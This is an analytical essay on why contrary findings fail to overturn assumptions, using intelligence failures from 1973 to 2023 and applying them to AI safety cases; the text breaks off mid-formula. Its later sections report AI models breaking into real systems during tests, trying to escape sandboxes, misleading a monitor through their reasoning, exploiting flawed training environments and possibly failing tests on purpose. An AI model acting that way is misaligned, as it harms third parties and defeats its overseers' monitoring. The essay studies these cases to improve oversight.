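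The Concept lasted until about 4:30 on the morning the war began, when new intelligence led Zeira to report that the enemy would attack at 6 p.m. The attack came at 2 p.m. The Agranat Commission also blamed his earlier promise that he could always give the army enough warning to call up its reserves in good order. The army had trusted this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with its regular forces, so a single mistaken estimate left Israel without enough warning or a prepared defence.

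### Israel, October 2023

On October 7, 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The attack surprised the Israeli army because it had assumed that Hamas did not want a big war and was not getting ready for one. The army admitted this in February 2025 when it summarised its own inquiries, as reported in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* recounts that this belief grew stronger in May 2021, when Israel concluded that an 11-day conflict had deterred Hamas from major action.

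Israeli intelligence uncovered an outline of Hamas's plan to attack Israel in 2018 and obtained a much more detailed version in May 2022, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan, which they called "Jericho Wall", regarded it as a guide for building up Hamas's forces, not as something Hamas was about to do. In November 2022, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages devoted one page to the possibility of a large above-ground attack, and called it a "raid" rather than an "invasion".

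Some of the officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the one from 2018. This mattered because an enemy is more likely to intend to carry out a plan it has refined for years than one it has drafted once. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, did not learn of the plan until the war had begun.

The belief that Hamas would not carry out its plan was plausible. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who turned the idea into an operational plan, opposed using it because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas. His superiors overruled him and removed him from his post.

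A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, argued most persistently that the plan was real. The press calls her V. or W. In July 2023 she warned that a Hamas exercise had closely followed the plan. In an email quoted by the American research institute IDA, she wrote that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division, told her it was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she tried again in late September, he put off the discussion until after the festival of Sukkot, and Hamas attacked the day after the festival ended.

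Officers had an explanation for each of the other signs too.

| Evidence | How officers explained it |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023: lookouts on the border saw Hamas fighters practising attacks on border posts and model tanks. | Hamas was keeping up its fighters' skills and morale. |
| October 6: the border was unusually quiet after a summer of Friday riots. | Things had calmed down. |
| That night: Hamas activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. | It had done so before without attacking. |
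| That night: there were suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. | Hamas was nervous because of leaks that Israel might assassinate its leaders. |

Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, counted 45 SIM cards but discounted the number because it had seen a similar one a year earlier, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Ynetnews has since reported that Hamas originally planned to invade during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022. If so, the earlier SIM cards, which had seemed harmless, may have been preparation for an attack that Hamas postponed. The calm of May 1973 may have misled Israel in the same way.

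Around midnight, General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, began discussing explanations with his intelligence chief. According to a timeline in The Jerusalem Post, they considered an unspecified but not very serious attack, a drill, and a raid at a few points by at most dozens of fighters. They did not consider an invasion, so further evidence could only move them from one wrong explanation to another.

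At 4 a.m. Halevi held a conference call and ordered more drone surveillance. He avoided more visible measures because they might reveal to Hamas that Israel was monitoring the SIM cards. As in 1973, commanders were so anxious to protect a source of warning that they made little use of it. The army's inquiry found that they could have raised readiness without exposing the source (Ynetnews, *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*). Hamas attacked at 6:29 a.m. and broke through the border at more than 60 places. Israeli planners had prepared for eight at most (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*).

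### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They were wrong about nearly all of it. In *Case Study: Iraq*, a chapter of its 2005 report, a presidential commission accepted that analysts had reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors before. But it blamed them for letting a reasonable hypothesis become a presumption that evidence could no longer change.

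Some of the analysts mistook missing evidence for a sign of concealment, partly in reaction to an earlier mistake. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone had expected.

Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". They took the denial as confirmation of their theory, just as they would have taken an admission.

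The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons was hardly better supported. Until 2001, analysts had reported no evidence of large-scale production. In October 2002 they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, though they admitted having "little specific information" about the stockpile. They relied mainly on satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots. At one site somebody had levelled the topsoil, which analysts took as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

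It is a mistake to treat an empty search as evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose Iraq had hidden its weapons so well that a search of a suspected site would miss them 80 per cent of the time. If Iraq had no weapons, every search would come up empty. One empty search is then 1.25 times as likely if there are no weapons as if there are, which is weak evidence that there are none. Ten independent empty searches are about nine times as likely if there are no weapons. Good concealment makes each empty search less informative, but it can't turn one into evidence that the weapons exist. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in the months before the invasion.

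Analysts also built new assessments on old ones without carrying over the doubts, a practice that a Senate committee called "layering", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. One CIA analyst told the presidential commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from the confidence about biological weapons. The confidence about biological weapons came almost entirely from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up.

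A search of Iraq after the March 2003 invasion, not an internal review, overturned the estimate. The Iraq Survey Group, an American search team, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since. It also found that Saddam Hussein had never given up on resuming chemical work once sanctions ended, so the analysts had been partly right about his aims.

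### Cuba, 1962

On September 19, 1962, American intelligence agencies concluded that the main purpose of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba was to defend Fidel Castro's government, and that the Soviet Union was unlikely to install nuclear missiles there. They judged that installing them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything Moscow had so far accepted. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA board that produced the estimate, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that they had missed the Soviet decision "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Much the same belief about an enemy's good sense misled Israel in 1973 and 2023.

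Contrary evidence began to arrive almost at once. From mid-September, a few observers on the ground in Cuba reported seeing what looked like large missiles. The CIA's inspector general later found eight such reports among more than a thousand items, and Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts hesitate. But aerial photographs had repeatedly shown ground observers to be wrong, and the agency had even required analysts to check certain reports against photographs, according to a CIA memorandum (1962). Meanwhile, officials were keeping U-2 spy planes away from western Cuba for fear of losing one, so nobody was taking the photographs analysts were waiting for.

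John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected all along that missiles were coming, and he pressed for more flights. On October 14 a U-2 photographed the sites. Within days, the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) listed eight launchers and sixteen medium-range missiles. According to Kent, his colleagues realised their error on October 15, 26 days after the estimate.

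The analysts changed their minds so quickly because photographs could settle the question. Massed troops in a photograph may be an invasion force or an exercise, but a medium-range missile beside its launcher has no innocent explanation. The estimate had also discussed such missiles by name, though only to call them unlikely. CIA's *Revisiting Sherman Kent's defense* criticises the analysts for dismissing this alternative, but because the estimate had included it, nobody had to invent a new theory to explain the photographs. McCone's position also helped, because he could argue for the flights at the highest level, while a lieutenant with the same suspicion could only have written a memorandum.

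The procedure for revising estimates contributed much less. Kent's board began each working day by looking for news that might require a revision, but it reopened an estimate only if the subject was still important and the new evidence was firm and pointed to a significant change. The early reports did not meet this standard. Kent conceded that they could at most have justified softening the wording and noting a new uncertainty, and he doubted that this would have moved the government to act. He defended the high standard because a lower one would have meant reopening estimates almost daily.

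### Minds, organisations or ambiguous evidence

Historians disagree about why such assumptions last, and many emphasise how the people in charge thought. The Agranat Commission accused Military Intelligence of "obdurate adherence" to the Concept and criticised Zeira's excessive self-confidence. Zeira's deputy for research, Arye Shalev, testified that he had been willing to reassess the Concept from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations had never departed from it. The Senate committee on Iraq blamed "group think", according to PBS's *Intelligence failures background report*. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* objects that analysts must always choose between alternatives, and that a flexible working assumption is not a dogma. That is a fair description of how analysts ought to work, but Shalev's record suggests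 that he did not apply this flexibility in practice.

Other writers put more weight on organisations and politics. In 1973 a single branch of the army produced all of Israel's national intelligence estimates, so the government had no second opinion to compare them with. The army's inquiry into the last night before the 2023 attack concluded that an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had seen all the information. Jones and Pinfold focus on earlier policy set by the prime minister's office, arguing that intelligence officers deferred to its priorities and that reports of a change in Hamas's behaviour were never enough to change those priorities. Shlaim (1976) warns in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that countries surprised by a war often make their intelligence services the scapegoat.

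Political influence on the Iraq intelligence is also disputed. The presidential commission found no evidence that pressure had altered the analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift from earlier assessments to that of October 2002 suggested, but did not prove, undue influence by policymakers.

Kent mostly blamed the evidence. He wrote that the mass of reports on Cuba contained items to support or destroy almost any hypothesis, and that no intelligence system could reliably predict such a decision. An enemy's secrecy can make even honest sources misleading. Two days before the 1973 war, at least 93 per cent of Egyptian officers did not know it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Most could have sincerely told an Israeli spy that they were on an exercise.

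The explanations do not apply equally to every case. Ambiguity cannot explain the failure on the final day before the 1973 war, when most of the specialists had read the signs correctly but their conclusion did not reach the government. Bar-Joseph, quoted by Milshtein (2026) in *50 years and one day*, says that many voices in Military Intelligence warned of danger in 1973, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Testimony to an army review identified only two or three junior officers who insisted that Hamas could carry out its plan. A better route for dissent would have helped more in 1973 than in 2023, when far fewer people dissented. Israel had designed its reforms after 1973 largely to address the earlier problem of dissent not being passed on.

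Doran argues in *Hidden calculation behind Yom Kippur War* that even if Israel's leaders had known the 1973 attack was coming, they would have underestimated its force and might have acted much as they did.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All four cases are famous because somebody made a serious mistake, so they are a poor guide to how often people are wrong to dismiss a warning. Suppose an intelligence service dismisses 200 warnings over some decades, and 190 of them are false alarms. Historians will write about the other ten and may conclude that dismissing warnings leads to disaster, although the service was right 95 per cent of the time. To test that conclusion, they would also have to study the 190 forgotten cases. The closest example here is Zeira's forecast for May 1973, which is remembered only because of what happened in October.

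Hindsight also makes the important reports easier to find. Anyone who knows about the missiles in Cuba can pick out the eight reports that pointed to them, but an analyst in September 1962 had to find them among a thousand others. Kent warned against always predicting the worst, because officials would soon stop listening or would panic and do something drastic. The war in Iraq is an example of what can happen when a government accepts an alarming estimate that is wrong.

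The evidence on the October 2023 attack is still incomplete, and much of what is public comes from the army's investigations of itself. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, Helm (2026) reports that Israel had not set up a state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, and that critics of the government warned that evidence was disappearing and memories were becoming less reliable.

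Some criticisms do not depend on knowing the outcome. Dayan and Elazar were wrong to be reassured by devices that were off, whether or not Egypt attacked. Treating Iraq's denial as confirmation was bad reasoning whether or not the tubes were for centrifuges. The same is true of some failures to take precautions. The Agranat Commission held that Elazar should have recommended a large mobilisation on October 5, 1973, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. In 2023, Finkelman recalled his brigade commanders during the night but left the battalion commanders on leave. He already thought that dozens of fighters might be about to cross the border, which was reason enough to recall the battalion commanders without foreseeing an invasion.

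## Why contrary findings fail to change a safety case

A safety case can stay unchanged after a contrary finding even if nobody hides or denies the finding. The people responsible read it, conclude, for reasons that sound sensible, that it changes little, and then do the same with the next one, much as intelligence analysts did in 1973 and 2002. Five habits make this likely: judging findings one at a time, explaining them after the fact, treating a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety, narrowing what the case covers, and letting people who have to defend the original conclusion decide what the findings mean.

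### Findings judged one at a time

Suppose a safety team is 95 per cent confident in an assumption behind its safety case, which means odds of 19 to 1. The team then receives a contrary finding that is twice as probable if the assumption is false as if it is true. Dividing the odds by this likelihood ratio of 2 leaves 9.5 to 1, or about 90.5 per cent confidence. Few people would reopen a safety case over such a small change.

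| Independent findings, each with a ratio of 2 | Odds in favour | Confidence if findings add up | Confidence if each is dismissed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% | 95% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 1 | 37% | 95% |

The reviewers in the last column may be right that each finding is weak on its own. They go wrong by resetting their confidence in the assumption to 95 per cent before each new finding. After five findings, they still trust the assumption even though it is more likely false than true.

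The calculation is valid only if the findings are independent. Five alerts from the same software bug count as one finding, which should lower confidence only to 90.5 per cent. The calculation also has to include evidence for the assumption, since five equally strong supporting findings would bring confidence back to 95 per cent.

Anthropic's models, for example, learn partly by practising in "environments", exercises that reward success, and a flawed environment can reward cheating. In its August 31 post, Anthropic reported that automated monitors had flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. When the company froze all changes in April and checked properly, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. A single flag is often a false alarm, but many flags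 together are evidence about the whole training process, which reviewers miss if they judge each flag separately.

### Explanations supplied after the fact

Suppose a company is 95 per cent confident that its model respects limits, but in a test the model edits a file it was told to leave alone. The company would have expected such an edit in 50 per cent of such tests if the model did not respect limits, and in 5 per cent if it did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, and the company's confidence should fall to about 66 per cent.

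Then someone suggests that the instruction may have been garbled. A well-behaved model might easily edit the file in that case, so the company now puts the chance of this result from a well-behaved model at 40 per cent. The ratio drops to 50/40, or 1.25, and confidence falls only to 94 per cent.

Whether the company can justify the 40 per cent figure depends on how common garbled instructions are. Suppose a well-behaved model edits the file only when the instruction is garbled, and does so in 80 per cent of those cases. The original 5 per cent then implies that one test in 16 has a garbled instruction, while 40 per cent implies that half do. Somebody can check this in the logs. If this particular instruction turns out to have been garbled, the explanation deserves much more weight, but the company still has to show that a well-behaved model would have reacted in the same way.

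Anthropic's discussion of its simulated break-ins, in which even its newer models sometimes took severely harmful actions, is an example of fairly considering whether a contrary finding can be explained away. Anthropic suggested that the models might have recognized the simulation, for instance because its human characters wrote like language models, and so correctly concluded that nobody was at risk. It also considered a less comfortable explanation, that an impossible task had led the models into biased reasoning, and did not choose between the two. The first explanation can be tested, because if it is correct, harmful actions should become rarer as the simulation becomes more convincing.

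### Silence read as safety

Finding no misbehaviour is evidence of good behaviour only if the model could not have hidden it. But one reason people give for thinking a model can't hide misbehaviour is that nobody has seen it do so, which means they are using the same lack of observations to support both claims.

A numerical example shows what is wrong with this. Before looking at any records, a company estimates a 10 per cent chance that its model misbehaves and an independent 20 per cent chance that the model can hide misbehaviour. Its monitoring catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour that the model can't hide and none of the rest. After a clean record, the chance of misbehaviour falls from 10 to 3 per cent, so the record is some evidence that the model behaves well. But the chance that the model can hide misbehaviour rises slightly, from 20 to almost 22 per cent, because a model that can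 do so is more likely to produce a clean record. Most of the remaining 3 per cent is the chance that the model is misbehaving and hiding it.

Now suppose the company cites its clean record as proof that the model is bad at hiding things, and lowers the 20 per cent to 5. When it repeats the calculation with this figure, its estimate of the chance of misbehaviour halves to 1.6 per cent, even though the company has learned nothing new.

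Anthropic's argument is only partly circular, because the company also directly tests whether its models can conceal their reasoning and actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities is probably true for now, though he is sceptical of much of the evidence. He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice severe misbehaviour, given that it discovered the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The company's monitors also depend on what models write. The monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could see that reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed it.

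A lack of contrary findings is better evidence when the search has been shown to find problems. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The result is therefore a reasonable sign that the search works, although the incidents Anthropic already knew about may be easier to find than any it has missed.

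### Narrowed scope

People can also defend a claim against contrary evidence by reading it more narrowly. For example, they might read "the model does not attack real systems" as "the model does not attack real systems in ordinary use", so that a break-in during a test no longer counts against it. The narrower claim may well be true, but the safety case's conclusion depended on the broader one, so its authors need to narrow the conclusion too or argue separately that testing is safe.

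Definitions can prevent contrary findings from changing a safety case before anything has gone wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report defines misalignment as severe if it could contribute to one of the listed pathways to catastrophe. He counts eight pathways and objects that the analysis concentrates on intentional harm, although much of the damage in OpenAI's incident was incidental. Two of the report's main claims concern "severe" misalignment, so misbehaviour that fits no pathway can't count against them, however alarming it is. This makes the claims harder to refute with unexpected behaviour, even if nobody wrote the definitions with the July incidents in mind.

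### Authors who must defend their own conclusion

The people who write a safety case know the arguments for it better than anyone. If they accept a contrary finding, they will have to admit a mistake and perhaps delay a product. This can affect which findings they regard as noise, even if they are honest.

Anthropic faced a choice of this kind when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on early forms of exercises that taught it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The other was not, and it did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but Anthropic judged the difference to be within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it.

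The company now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake. It later scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10 (worst). The released model had a median of 4, and a version trained on more of the exercises had a median of 2. The original difference may have been too small to distinguish from noise. But the company also had a commercial reason to call it noise, and people inside a company can't easily tell how much such a reason has influenced them.

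External reviewers have less stake in defending a safety case than the company that wrote it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. He also complains that the report several times concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

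Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) argues that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret what they find accordingly. Some argument for safety is nearly always available, whether or not the system is safe, so she would have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe.

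Her best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case did not identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's summary, he also found that safety cases had contributed to the accident by creating a "culture of paper safety".

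Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Feakins and colleagues argue that paper safety results from badly prepared safety cases, and that a proper case grows out of a continuing search for hazards. They see the same worry in Ryan Greenblatt's argument that AI safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to reform safety cases, and proposed renaming them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that idea.

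The replies refute the claim that safety cases are bound to fail, but not Leveson's main point. People writing a document to justify using a system have a reason to prefer reassuring evidence. A hazard analyst at the same company may feel the same commercial pressure, but their job is to find problems.

### What the psychology experiments found

In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to pick out the real suicide note from each of 25 pairs. They told some people they had got 24 right and others 10, regardless of how they had done. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the scores. People who had been given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people who had been given low scores rated theirs. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

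Explaining a belief may help it survive contrary evidence. In a 1980 study, Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people two invented case histories suggesting that risk-taking made someone a better firefighter, or a worse one. Many kept the belief after learning that the cases were fictitious, and writing out a reason for it seemed to make it stronger. In 2007, McFarland and colleagues replicated this persistence of belief using fake test scores, but it largely disappeared when they told people that the test was bogus as well as the scores. So a fuller retraction may remove a belief that a partial one leaves in place.

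In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper published a classic experiment on biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it agrees with you. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that capital punishment deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for some students, so that neither side's evidence was better overall. Students on both sides found the study that supported their view more convincing, and reported that their views had become more extreme after reading both.

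The first of these results has held up better than the second. In 2019, Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that people judged political information more favourably when it suited their side, with a modest average correlation of about 0.25. But when Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the capital punishment experiment in 1993, participants said their attitudes had become more extreme, while direct measurements did not show this. In three large survey experiments reported in 2020, one of them on capital punishment, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found that people on both sides generally changed their views in the direction of the evidence.

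The participants were mostly students and survey respondents, who had much less at stake than the engineers responsible for a safety case. The results suggest that these engineers will usually revise their views in the right direction when they see contrary evidence, but by too little.

### A misconfigured test or a misaligned model?

Anthropic's changing account of the July break-ins can be used to check whether the five habits describe real behaviour. In its July 30 post, Anthropic blamed operations more than alignment and thought the models had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems for simulations. It was also somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, though it warned against reading much into three incidents.

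Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on August 10, and the company replied on August 24. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, it attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Representative Greg Casar called the reply insufficient. He complained that Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results, and that nobody outside the company could check its assurances without the logs (Casar, 2026).

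On August 31, a week after the reply, Anthropic blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness, as well as a failure of operational security. It confirmed this diagnosis on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later agreed that the letter could have been handled better.

There is a good case for blaming the test. Anthropic's prompts told the models to attack something, told them wrongly that they had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looked real did not prove much. The models also responded to clear information when they got it:

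- In reruns with a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unmodified reruns, and in none after a note from the operator prohibiting access.
- The internal research model always gave up soon after losing its target if the instructions offered a penalty-free way to end the task.
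- The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

The case for blaming the model is strongest for Mythos 5. Fresh copies that saw its evidence out of context judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, but the model itself had clearly said so in about 1 per cent of its actions. In reruns of its decision to upload the package, it said the target might be real about 11 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent when the evidence for this was stronger, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns either way. When it admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56 per cent of cases it went back to claiming certainty that nothing was real, and in 7 per cent it stopped or scaled back.

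Comparisons between models matter most here, because a faulty test can't explain why one model behaves much worse than others in the same test. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 12 to 39 per cent for the seven other models. Mythos 5 also tried to escape its sandbox in about 60 per cent of simulated software tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic confirms that the British institute's tests had no such misconfiguration.

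Both explanations are partly right. The July break-ins would probably not have happened without the misconfiguration, which also explains most of what the early Opus 4.6 did, but not what Mythos 5 did. The letter's statement about "misaligned goals" may be true, since investigators found no goal beyond the exercise, but whether the models were misaligned is a broader question.

This episode shows several of the habits. Anthropic explained the finding after the fact, with a cause that was real but insufficient, and the letter narrowed the question to goals. The July post also too readily took reassurance from the research model's decision to stop, which the model repeated within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. The British institute had published its incident 20 days before the letter, so there was already public evidence that the misconfiguration could not be the full explanation.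 These habits delayed the correction, but Anthropic still changed its mind about a month after its first post, by running experiments that could have proved its original view right.

### When keeping the assumption is right

Sometimes a contrary finding should change very little. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from Switzerland to Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Most physicists still believed that nothing travels faster than light, because a century of independent evidence supported it. They suspected an undiscovered error, and the following year the team traced much of the discrepancy to a loose fibre-optic cable.

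Keeping an assumption despite a contrary finding can be right. If confidence in the assumption starts at 99.9 per cent, a finding that is ten times as likely if the assumption is false lowers it only to 99 per cent. Keeping the assumption is also right when the finding is about equally likely whether the assumption is true or false, or when somebody has separately confirmed an innocent explanation and shown that it is enough to produce the result. But assumptions about a new AI model are seldom as well established as the speed of light. Many rest on a few months of use and on tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

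Even when a safety case's authors are justified in keeping an assumption after a contrary finding, they should record their lower confidence in it and assess the next finding from that level. They also have to check whether the new figure is high enough to support their conclusion. If a safety case needs 95 per cent confidence in an assumption and a finding reduces it to 90.5 per cent, the assumption is still probably true, but the case no longer meets its own standard.

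## Writing assumptions that evidence can overturn

If a company writes down in advance what evidence would count against an assumption, and how much of it would overturn the assumption, its staff will have less room to explain away a contrary finding. It can keep these statements in an assumption register, a list with one entry for each assumption in the safety case.

Suppose that a fictional company, Marlow, lets a coding agent work on its internal software. Its safety case assumes that the agent takes at most 1 unauthorised action, such as using a password nobody gave it, per 100,000 runs. Marlow could build its register in six steps:

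1. List every assumption. Go through the safety case claim by claim and ask what else has to be true for the evidence to support the claim. At least two people should do this separately, because authors overlook what they take for granted.
2. Name the claims that depend on each assumption. Marlow uses the low rate of unauthorised actions to argue that sabotage is unlikely, and also that its staff have time to investigate every alert.
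3. State what people would observe if the assumption were false. Marlow would expect more unauthorised actions in its logs. "The agent would turn out to be unsafe" is too vague to check.
4. Attach an indicator and a limit, so that everyone knows in advance which number is too high.
5. Name an owner, meaning one person who checks the indicator and has to report a breach.
6. Set the conditions under which the safety case lapses, such as a new version of the model.

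A company that starts with the indicators will probably choose things it already measures. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bias in safety cases for self-driving vehicles, where engineers who collect evidence before working out the argument tend to build the argument around that evidence. The paper cites the review of the Nimrod crash as an example of what can result.

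### Recording reasons for doubt

Eliminative argumentation is a method of building confidence in a claim by listing the defeaters and ruling them out one at a time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. Suppose Marlow claims that its agent can't break out of its sandbox because it failed a hundred times in testing:

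- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. The sandbox software may have a flaw that the agent could exploit.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The agent may have failed on purpose.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim. The test machine may have had stricter settings than the real one.

People who look only for proof that the agent can escape will miss the last two, which leave the claim without support even if it is true.

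*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires a systematic search for defeaters as part of writing a safety case. Under this approach, a case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. New defeaters can still appear after deployment, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes ranking them so that the team investigates the most significant first.

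A refuted defeater can become valid again if the assumption used to refute it stops being true. For example, Marlow might assume that its model is too weak to recognise a test, and so dismiss the possibility that its agent failed on purpose. A stronger model could make that assumption false, so it needs its own entry in the register.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers, finds that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, and introduces a standard form with fields for the affected claim, the reasoning, the conditions that trigger the problem, the monitoring and the remaining risk. In one example, a drone's safety case assumed that combining several sensors made obstacle detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors. The card records that the problem occurs in glare near the horizon or partial cloud and that it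 appeared in 15 of 100 test missions, so an engineer who joins the project later can see when to expect it.

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that filling in such cards thoroughly takes a lot of time. They also complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which give a team nothing specific to look for. A worse problem is what they call defeater hacking, where authors record many trivial doubts and leave out serious ones to make a case look robust. The cards can't prevent this, and nobody has yet studied how well people outside the research team use them. The earlier *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, which a team could use as a checklist to help catch omissions.

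Keeping the records up to date is expensive too. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes maintaining safety cases by hand as slow, costly and prone to inconsistencies, especially when the system changes quickly. AI models change quickly, so a company may do better to keep thirty entries current than to let three hundred go out of date.

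### Indicators from self-driving cars

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator sets a limit on a measured quantity and links that quantity to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard requires some of these to be leading indicators, which give warning before a serious loss. An unexpected activation of a car's fail-safe is one example. Lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, reveal a problem only after it has done damage.

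Under the standard, a breach means the claim is false. But a claim can be false without a breach, because an indicator detects only some of the ways the claim could fail. An indicator within its limit is therefore much weaker evidence for the claim than a breach is against it.

Loba and colleagues use the example of an automated truck that is not designed for heavy snow to describe what should happen when a safety indicator exceeds its limit. The truck's safety case claims that it can recognise heavy snow, and the indicator is the share of heavy snowfalls it misses. If that share is too high, engineers look for the cause. They may find that they set the limit badly and adjust it, or they may have to change the sensors or the conditions in which the truck drives, and revise the argument to match.

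Early limits are partly guesses, so adjusting one is sometimes right, but it is also the easiest way to stop a breach from counting. Marlow should require someone other than the indicator's owner to approve any increase, and should keep the original breach on record as a contrary finding.

Ratiu and colleagues also warn that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and that a response may come too late to prevent harm. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious incident happens and no lower-level indicator has breached its limit, the company is measuring the wrong things. If an indicator breaches its limit again before staff have finished analysing the last breach, they are falling behind.

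### Calculating a limit

Marlow monitors 400,000 runs. If its assumption is true, it should expect at most 4 unauthorised actions, but it could see 6 or 7 by chance. It needs a limit high enough to avoid frequent false alarms and low enough to catch a real increase.

When events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them when the expected number is *λ*:

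```
P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!
```

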